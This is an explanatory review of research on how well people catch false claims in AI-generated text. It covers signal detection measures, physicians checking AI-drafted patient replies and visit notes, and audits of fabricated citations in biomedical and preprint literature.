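# How well people catch false claims made by AI, and how trust in the source affects it

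## How missed errors, false alarms and trust are measured

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes fluent prose on request. People use language models to draft clinical notes, letters, news copy, reference lists and comments on schoolwork. Some of this output is wrong, so people commonly check a draft before anyone sends it, publishes it or acts on it. Researchers in medicine, psychology, education and computer science have tried to measure how well this checking works, mostly with tools from older research on how people detect faint or rare signals.

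A reviewer is anyone who must accept, correct or reject a text before it is used, such as a lay reader deciding whether to believe a headline, or a physician checking a visit note that an AI system drafted from a recording of the conversation with the patient. The note might make about forty separate claims, including that the patient takes a blood-pressure tablet every morning, when she told the physician that she stopped in March. This is a false claim, meaning a statement that is untrue or not supported by the source it should rest on, whoever wrote it. A plausible false claim from a language model is called a hallucination. The physician can correct the sentence or sign the note with the error in it.

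### Two different questions

The physician has to judge whether a claim is false, but much of the research asks people to judge whether a machine wrote the text. Machines and people both write many true sentences and many false ones, so skill at one task is little evidence of skill at the other.

Recognizing AI authorship and recognizing false claims are easy to confuse because the statistics look the same. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) had participants judge whether their teammates were AI or human, and scored them with AI teammates as the "signal" and human ones as the "noise". A high score means that someone is good at identifying AI, but it doesn't show whether they would notice a false statement made by one. Teachers face the authorship question when detection software gives them a report such as "AI content: 87%".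 *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* treats that number as a possible anchor, which can influence a teacher's judgment of the essay before they read it closely. A belief about who wrote a text can therefore change how the reader treats its content, which is a reason to measure the two judgments separately.

### Hits, misses, sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory sorts a reviewer's decisions into four kinds. Flagging a false claim is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Flagging a true claim is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct rejection (the reviewer rightly rejects the idea that the claim is wrong). Some AI papers treat "this is correct" as the positive verdict, so their "false positive" is a miss in these terms.

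The number of errors a reviewer catches means little without the number of false alarms. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports an extreme case in which six language models reviewed statistical claims for problems, and all six criticised every valid claim. A reviewer that criticises everything will also criticise the flawed claims, so counting those criticisms would have made the models look very good at catching errors. The paper instead counted only reviews that identified the actual flaw.

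Two numbers summarise the hit rate and the false-alarm rate together:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The picture behind the formulas is that every claim arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. True claims arouse less on average and false claims more, with a bell curve of the same width for each. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks, and a d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell false claims from true ones at all. The criterion, c, is the amount of suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A higher c means fewer flags of either kind. (At rates of exactly 0% or 100% z is infinite, so researchers nudge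 such rates inwards, for example by counting 20 hits out of 20 as 20.5 out of 21.)

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. She flags 60% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, so she misses 20 false claims and wrongly flags 95 true ones. Her d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53, and her c is about 0.51.

If she comes to trust the system, she still reads as closely and notices the same oddities, but she wants stronger grounds before she flags a claim, so c rises to 1.0. Her ability to tell true claims from false ones, d′, is unchanged, but her hit rate falls to about 41% and her false-alarm rate to about 4%. She now misses about 30 false claims, ten more than before, and flags about 37 true ones.

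Trust can also lead a reader to skip some claims. If she checks every second claim as carefully as before and accepts the rest unread, her hit rate and false-alarm rate both halve, and this time d′ drops too.

| Reviewer of 1,000 claims, 50 of them false | False claims missed | True claims flagged | d′ | c | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 95 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 88.5% |
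| Wants stronger grounds | about 30 | about 37 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 93.4% |
| Checks every second claim | 35 | about 48 | 1.12 | 1.08 | about 92% |
| Flags nothing | 50 | 0 | undefined | undefined | 95.0% |

The last column, overall accuracy, makes both kinds of trust look like an improvement, and the reviewer who checks nothing scores highest. Agreeing with the machine raises accuracy whenever the machine is mostly right. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar objection to the usual practice in human-computer interaction research of scoring users on accuracy and on agreement with the AI. Neither score shows whether a design has changed how much evidence people require before they decide.

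The opposite mistake is to treat extra suspicion as skill. *Bad News* is an online game meant to teach players the tricks of disinformation, and players call more fake headlines false afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game*, a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, found that in all but two cases the game made players more likely to answer "false" without making them better at telling fake headlines from true ones. Skill and suspicion can also go together. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis, found that older participants were both better at telling true news from false and more inclined to call any headline false. Both differences help them catch false headlines, so counting only those catches would overstate their skill.

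Many studies of news have people rate items on a scale instead of flagging them, and report discernment, which is the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Like d′, discernment can't be calculated without true items, which studies often leave out. *The news we use* (Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review in which 45% of fake-news studies used both real and fake stories and only 7% reported how well people told them apart.

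### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The share of a reviewer's flags that are correct depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of reviewed claims that are false. The first reviewer flags 60% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If half the claims are false, 86% of her flags are correct. If her rates stay the same, that figure falls to 24% at a base rate of 5%, and to about 6% at 1%, so most of the claims she flags and looks up turn out to be true.

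Software can also raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare, and someone has to check each flag by hand. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that look for made-up references and estimated how many of their flags would be correct at a fabrication rate of about 2%, which the paper treats as realistic for a publication venue. About 16% of the flags from the best independent tool would be correct. The most aggressive tools caught at least 87% of the fabrications, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags would be correct.

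The base rate of errors is hard to establish because it depends on who counts them and how they define an error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives two examples from clinical notes. In a five-country study by Bergman and colleagues, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-generated notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Vachhani and colleagues ran one automated judge on the same 100 notes under two definitions of hallucination and got hallucination rates of 35.2% and 9.1%. Any estimate of the share of errors that reviewers catch is therefore uncertain too, unless the researchers planted the errors themselves.

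*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the standard rule for choosing the reviewer's criterion, which depends on the probability of a signal (here, a false claim), the reviewer's sensitivity and how bad each kind of error is. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best c for the 1,000 claims is about 1.9, which minimizes total errors but lets 44 of the 50 false claims through. Her original c of 0.51 is best only if one miss is as bad as roughly nine false alarms, and a c of 1.0 only if it is as bad as roughly four. A physician who worries about a wrong drug in the record may well put the ratio higher than nine, but somebody skimming a meeting summary may not.

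So a rise in c is not in itself a blunder. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI and reaches a compatible result: when the AI is more accurate than the person, a general readiness to accept its advice improves performance, and when the person is more accurate it can do harm. (The sign runs the other way in that paper, where a positive c means a tendency to reject advice.)

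All this arithmetic assumes that the reviewer's behaviour stays the same, but in practice it changes. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that observers became much worse at finding targets in pictures when the targets were rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives the size of the change as a rise in misses from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and they have found it with letters, road hazards, baggage scans and mammograms.

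Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the observers' criterion for reporting one was much higher, by 1.80 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. They could still tell targets from distractors, but they had come to expect no target and needed more evidence before saying yes. The shift was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices. The average shift is probably somewhat inflated, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

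Attention also seems to matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. Their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most misses of rare targets to the searcher's mind wandering. A searcher whose mind wanders is more like the reviewer in the table who skips every second claim than the one who raises her standard of evidence.

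According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misses, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped people find more rare targets was short bursts of trials in which targets were common and observers were told whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, as one would expect if observers lowered their criterion for reporting a target.

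It is uncertain how far this carries over to prose, because Caruso and colleagues' studies used images, objects, shapes and letters. The shift was also larger when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and a physician who signs notes seldom finds out which sentences were false. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without such feedback, they become more liberal when a category is rare and start to count doubtful cases as members of it. By analogy, the physician's criterion might rise less than a laboratory observer's, or even fall.

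The closest tests on text used headlines. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, randomly assigned people to a news feed that was mostly true or mostly false. People made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever type of headline was less common, and after seeing many true headlines they were more likely to believe a false one. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports the same pattern in a replication that paid participants for accuracy, and explains it as a sensible prior, because a quick guess of "true" is usually correct in a feed where nearly all the headlines are true. An experiment by Altay and colleagues, which Webster and colleagues summarise, found that the proportion of false news did not change how well people told true news from false, although a higher proportion made them overconfident.

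These results agree with the visual-search work, but a headline is a short, separate item with a question attached, and none of these experiments had people read a long document in which one sentence in fifty was wrong. The results may plausibly extend to AI drafts, but this is unproven. If they do, better models create a problem that Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raised in May 2026: people may stop checking once the answers are right often enough. Many laboratory studies would also overestimate how well people catch false claims, since the most common design in the 881 fake-news studies that Webster and colleagues examined uses equal numbers of real and fake stories.

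### Suspecting, checking and relying

Recording that a reviewer missed an error does not show where the reviewer went wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) splits the process into three steps. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source, and it has two layers, whether the person tries to check and whether they find the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects the decision.

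The physician checking the note about the blood-pressure tablet can fail at each point. She may never doubt the sentence. She may doubt it but be too busy to open the recording, or open it and listen to the wrong minute. She may even hear the patient say that she stopped taking the tablet in March, then forget to change the note. The signed note looks the same in every case, but fixing one failure would not fix another. For example, a link to the right minute of the recording helps only a physician who already doubts the sentence.

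Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish two sources of doubt. A reader may notice something in the answer that seems wrong, such as an inconsistency or a conflict with what they already know. Or they may know that a category of content, such as citations or doses, tends to be wrong, and so check even a sentence that looks fine. A fluent hallucination contains few cues that would prompt the first kind of doubt. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the category of content, so the second kind remains largely an assumption.

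Blanchard and colleagues' main finding is that researchers measure reliance more often than verification or scepticism. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Only one, a quiz with a chatbot assistant by Pak and colleagues, lists signal-detection sensitivity and response bias as its outcome. Ten studies examine reliance alone, so when an intervention changes reliance, the researchers usually have to infer that scepticism or checking changed first. That inference can be wrong. In one experiment in the review, general distrust of AI rose, but specific false claims continued to influence people.

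Liu and colleagues, also in that review, logged what 77 people did while they worked with a model that the researchers had set up to give plausible misinformation. Among other habits, people who relied on the model too much visibly hesitated over false information and then accepted it despite their doubt.

The other study, *EduPanel* (2026), had experts check an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. By the formulas above, that is a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so they were both less sensitive and less ready to flag than the reviewer in the worked example. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They rarely revised their own ratings, even where they had marked the AI's rating as doubtful, so revisions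 alone would have been a poor measure of what they had noticed.

Questionnaires about trust don't solve this problem, because they measure an attitude, which can differ from how much people actually rely on the AI. In a shopping experiment that Blanchard and colleagues cite, people who searched with a language model reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues prefer records of behaviour, such as whether a user opened the source or changed the answer.

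### Automation bias and source credibility

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. The bias can lead to errors of omission, where the person misses a problem the machine did not point out, and errors of commission, where the person follows the machine's wrong advice. Overreliance is a related term for accepting AI output that is wrong, whatever the reason.

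The clearest estimate in that review comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these results should not be read as error rates in clinics. It is also unclear from the percentages whether the radiologists looked less carefully or looked just as carefully and deferred to the suggestion. According to the review, fluent, assured prose plausibly makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it covered had tested this directly.

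Source credibility is how expert and trustworthy the apparent source of a text seems to the reader. Because it is an impression, it can be high even for a source that is often wrong. Psychologists have long tested its effect by changing the byline on the same text. Unlike automation bias, it applies to human sources as much as to machines. A credible name may raise the reader's criterion before she starts reading, or it may lead her to think that checking is a waste of time. Recording only whether she believed the text doesn't distinguish these effects. If an experiment mixes true and false claims under each name and counts how many of each she flags, it can at least show whether the name changed her criterion, her sensitivity or both.

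## Physicians checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through a patient portal, a website or app connected to their medical record. Biro and Ratwani report in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* that primary care physicians get almost 50 of these messages a day. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply, and the physician can edit it, send it unchanged or write her own.

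In April 2025 Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* on how well physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty practising primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed and edited 18 draft replies to common patient messages, then sent them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained errors.

One draft had a typing error in the name of a medication, which could lead a patient to look up or ask for the wrong drug. Another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, so a patient who followed it might go without a recommended dose. The third did not treat a patient's description of a possible blood clot as urgent, though a clot can travel to the lungs and kill within hours. The fourth replied to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused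 by a lack of insulin. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and a parent who followed it would have kept the child at home.

The ketoacidosis draft shows why checking each sentence is not enough. Everything in it might be true of stomach viruses, but it is dangerous because it lacks a warning, and the physician will notice that only if she thinks of ketoacidosis herself.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and on average they missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Only five flagged the problem in the ketoacidosis draft. That 75% miss rate is slightly too high to fit the other figures, perhaps because the summaries count flagging and correcting differently. One physician dealt with all four errors, but this could easily be luck. If every physician had a one-in-three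 chance of catching each error, there would be about a one-in-five chance that someone in a group of 20 would catch all four.

Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. Those physicians had read enough to change something, so inattention to the whole message can't explain all the misses. A hospital therefore can't assume that an edited draft has been checked for errors.

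Afterwards, 95% of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. At least four physicians therefore called the drafts trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate. The favourable ratings are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of these errors and a physician who missed the ketoacidosis had no reason to think that draft unsafe. For the same reason, a hospital would learn little about the drafts' safety by asking its physicians whether they trust them.

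### Does the result apply to real clinics?

With 20 physicians, the miss rate for any one draft is imprecise. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%. Recruiting more physicians would narrow that range, but the study would still cover only four errors, and a different four might be much easier or harder to spot. Neither small sample makes the estimate predictably too high or too low.

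The experiment also had no group of physicians who wrote replies without AI. Some of them might also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug. They would be very unlikely to have made the same typing error, but they might have made others. The two-thirds figure therefore estimates how often review failed, not how much harm the drafts added. Without a false-alarm rate for the 14 sound drafts, we also can't tell whether the physicians had poor sensitivity or a high criterion.

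Biro and Ratwani offer several explanations from older research, including automation bias and the tendency to overlook less likely diagnoses after someone suggests a likely one. These are plausible, but the experiment varied none of the conditions needed to distinguish them.

Physicians may be less careful in a simulation than in practice because they know that no patient will come to harm. Or they may be more careful, because they know that researchers will examine their edits and because 18 messages in a research session is a lighter load than 50 between appointments.

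Clinic records show a clearer difference from Biro's experiment, in which physicians had to review and edit every draft. At work, physicians often ignore the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In one, clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts, and in another they used about 20% of 9,621. In a third, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. The experiment therefore probably overstates the share of faulty drafts that reach patients, even if it accurately reflects the errors physicians miss in the drafts they keep.

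The experiment's error rate may have the opposite effect. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, whereas about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death in a study of 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients, which Hu and colleagues summarise. If serious errors are rarer in practice than in the experiment, the low-prevalence effect suggests that physicians would miss more than two thirds of them. Biro and colleagues suggested that vigilance may have fallen because most of the drafts were sound, but they could not test this because they used only one error rate.

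The number of dangerous replies that reach patients depends heavily on which drafts physicians use. As a rough calculation, suppose 70 of 1,000 drafts are dangerous, a rate of 7%. If physicians used every draft and missed two thirds of the dangerous ones, about 47 would reach patients. If they used a random fifth of the drafts and missed dangerous ones at the same rate, about nine would, and fewer if they tended to discard the bad ones. These rates come from different settings, so the totals are not forecasts.

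Physicians sometimes catch the kind of omission that most of Biro's participants missed. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 2026 study of 146,000 portal conversations at a rural health system. In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea, and the AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

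Two studies in the review by Hu and colleagues also suggest that editing can work well. In one, physicians kept the pleasantries from AI drafts but made substantive changes to the rest, although they spent longer reading and no less time replying. In the other, retina specialists compared several kinds of answer to 21 patient questions, and answers that an expert produced with GPT-4 scored best for quality. Neither result shows how often physicians missed errors, because a reply can be better than both the draft and what the physician would have written alone and still contain an error.

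### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

The best-known evidence that experts follow wrong AI suggestions is still the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which tested inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists. When the suggestion was wrong, the moderately experienced group rated only 24.8% of mammograms correctly, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. That was barely better than the inexperienced group. The very experienced group did much better but still got more than half of these cases wrong.

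The radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each accepted or rejected one suggested category while looking at the image. A physician reviewing a draft reply has to find which sentence is wrong, or whether something is missing, so the percentages do not apply to draft replies. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the drop comes from the loss of helpful advice.

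In a later eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median reader found 71% of the cancers without prompts but only 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. So at least some of the misses seem to happen because readers look less, not only because they demand stronger evidence. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

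Diagnosing written cases is closer to the task of answering patient messages. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

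Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians with flawed recommendations also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

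If the scores average all six cases and the damage was confined to the three flawed ones, the loss on those three was about 28 points. But the comparison group had good advice on every case, so some of that loss again comes from the other physicians missing that help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it. The Pakistani trial also doesn't show that training is useless. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, every participant had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done worse.

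Physicians do not always adopt a model's answers, though. The same review describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why access to the model helped so little, but physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, or asked the model the wrong questions. A warning that made physicians more suspicious of everything the model writes could make this problem worse.

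The timing of the draft may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment. Portal software that shows a finished draft beside the patient's message makes it easy for physicians to read the draft before deciding how they would answer.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* found a way to reduce the harm from AI errors. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Physicians who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence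 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

Both groups faced the same errors, so this comparison isolates the effect of the extra information better than the earlier trial isolates the effect of bad advice. However, it doesn't show how the physicians used that information. The traffic light averaged the ratings of three other language models. A red light may have prompted physicians to check the case, or they may simply have deferred to those ratings. Deferring would work only if the other models did not make the same mistakes.

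### Visit notes and chart summaries

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Biro and Ratwani describe a simulation in which two pairs, each a physician and a researcher playing the patient, read 11 scripts while two AI scribes took notes. Of the 44 drafts, 31 contained errors. There were 127 errors in total, or about four per faulty draft, and the most common was leaving out something from the conversation. The physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

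Physicians also reported omissions more often than false information when they commented on AI summaries of existing records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians gave written feedback on 147 summaries. They reported missing information 46 times and hallucinations or other incorrect information five times. One summary did not mention that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant. Another described a narrowed heart valve as "moderate" when the original note called it "severe", which could lead a physician to delay treatment. The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could take in only a few notes at a time, so newer systems may leave out less.

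These counts include only the errors that physicians noticed. The one-word change from "severe" to "moderate" leaves a plausible sentence, and a physician who did not open the original note would have no reason to question it. Kahl and colleagues argue that missing information is even harder to detect, though they did not measure this. Their argument makes sense, since a reader can doubt a false sentence but will notice an omission only by remembering the missing fact or checking the source. In Biro's experiment, 15 physicians missed the ketoacidosis omission and at least 13 missed each of the other errors, a difference too small to show whether omissions are harder to detect.

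The evidence that omissions are the main problem is also weaker than these studies suggest. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Twelve passes through the notes flagged 13,678 possible errors. Two AI models then tried to refute the 5,898 that seemed important enough, with instructions to reject every one they defensibly could, and 618 remained. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits.

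Much of that disagreement may come from how auditors count. The one earlier study that counted affected notes instead of errors found omissions in 18% of notes, and *One note in three* found them in 15.4%. These rates are close, so the share of errors that are omissions may depend mostly on how many other faults an auditor chooses to include. Changing only the instructions to the AI reviewers had an even larger effect, moving the share of possible errors that counted as real from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes had a verified failure.

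The audit measured what the scribes wrote, and people often defend AI scribes by pointing out that a clinician signs every note. A study at Yale School of Medicine, which Axios reported in May 2026, gives this defense some support. First-year medical students revised their own clinical notes with the help of AI drafts and generally maintained the quality of the notes, even though the drafts often left out important details such as how long a symptom had lasted. The students could notice missing details by comparing the draft with their own notes. A physician who starts from the scribe's draft can check it only against her memory of the visit, unless she goes back to the recording.

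## Fabricated references that passed peer review, publication and court filing

A reference is easier to check than a visit note. The physician may have only her memory to compare with the scribe's draft, but anyone with an internet connection can search for a cited paper and usually find out within a minute whether it exists. Checking whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it takes longer and often requires expertise.

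An invented reference looks right to a reader who does not search for it. Language models tend to format it correctly, credit it to real researchers and give it a plausible date, and a citation can make a claim seem better supported. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes a urology paper in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated, and all 18 closely matched the paper's narrow surgical subject.

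If a fabricated reference appears in print, almost certainly nobody who handled the paper looked it up, or nobody acted on what they found. There is also less room to argue about what counts as an error than there was with the clinical notes.

### Two audits of the scientific literature

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University's School of Nursing, became interested in fabricated references after making the mistake himself. An AI tool he was using to polish a manuscript inserted a reference to a study that did not exist. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the reference got through several layers of peer review before one editor caught it.

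Topaz and colleagues then audited 2.47 million open-access papers dated from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They published the results as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, and beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces a long extract. The papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists.

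Software compared each of those 97.1 million references with the article listed under its number. Where the two did not match, further filters, including a language model, removed mismatches caused by formatting, such as abbreviated titles. The software then looked for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if none of the four had it.

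The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 of the references checked. The rate rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In those seven weeks, one paper in 277 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Three reviewers checked 500 entries blind and found that 91% of the references the software flagged were fabricated, so a few hundred of the 4,046 may be mistakes. The check did not estimate how many fabrications the software missed.

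The audit can't show who or what invented each reference. Language models are the most obvious source, because the sharp rise began in mid-2024, after AI writing tools had spread and papers written with them had had time to be published. But the letter also mentions paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers for sale, and one pair of authors had 15 fabricated references across eleven papers in the same surgical journal. Most of the affected papers, however, had only one or two (Bove, 2026, *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*), which looks more like carelessness than fraud.

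At the time of the audit, publishers had not responded to the fake references in 98.4% of the affected papers. They probably hadn't noticed most of them, so the figure is weak evidence of how publishers act once told. It does suggest that readers seldom report fake references after publication, or that publishers seldom act on the reports.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues reported a far larger number in the same month, in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). They examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which authors post online before peer review, from three servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The rest were a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central.

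Zhao and colleagues' software searched for each title in large databases and, after several rounds of cleaning, still could not find some of them. Those references could still be real, because the software sometimes misread titles and the databases have gaps. The share of titles it could not find was fairly stable until late 2022 and then climbed. The researchers treated the earlier level as the ordinary error rate and attributed the excess to language models.

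By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections gained an estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. The method estimates the total but doesn't identify which references are invented. The arXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing also had a larger excess (a correlation of 0.44), which adds to the evidence from timing that language models are responsible.

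### Why the totals are so far apart

| | The *Lancet* audit | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Open-access biomedical papers | Preprints in many fields, plus biomedical papers |
| Period behind the total | January 2023 to February 2026 | 2025, with the last four months projected |
| References checked | 97.1 million, all with a PubMed identifier | 111 million, with or without one |
| What counts | A title that four databases lack, judged one reference at a time | The rise in titles that software cannot find |
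| Total | 4,046 | 146,932 |

The choice of papers explains less of the gap than one might expect, because both studies drew on PubMed Central. It accounts for 8,140 of the roughly 12,700 hallucinated citations that Zhao and colleagues estimate for August 2025. The *Lancet* audit checked about 39 references per paper, so its rate for late 2025 works out at about 0.013% of references, around one twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues found in the same archive.

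Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the *Lancet* audit's reliance on PubMed identifiers. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference had another article's identifier. Invented references with no identifier were among the 23% that the audit left out, along with websites and books.

Topaz and colleagues looked for grounds to clear each suspicious reference, which keeps their total low, but Zhao and colleagues' total would include the effect of anything else that made titles harder to find after 2022, such as a growing habit of citing obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues report that their estimate held up in sensitivity tests, and they regard it as a lower bound because their matching allows for misspellings and odd formatting.

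Neither audit was designed to count real titles with invented authors, or real papers that don't support the claim they are cited for. Both could also miss a fabricated reference that other papers have repeated. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, and they found a growing number of entries there that exist only because other papers cite them. A reader who finds such an entry may conclude that the paper is real.

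### What moderation and peer review remove

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many non-existent citations disappear on the way to publication. They found that 78.8% got past arXiv's moderators, who screen submissions before posting them. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so most of the other 21% disappeared when moderators rejected the whole manuscript, perhaps for unrelated faults.

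Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and report that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained. This is the closest figure in either audit to a miss rate for peer review. It could be too low, because authors may have cut some of the other citations for length, or too high, because the sample includes only preprints that a journal went on to publish and so leaves out any that reviewers rejected for fake references.

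The best-documented case of reviewers missing fabricated references comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where at least three reviewers read each paper. The organisers of the 2025 meeting told reviewers to flag hallucinations. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 accepted papers and list 100 hallucinated citations in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. Their report gives the number of affected papers as 51 in the text and 53 in the table heading.

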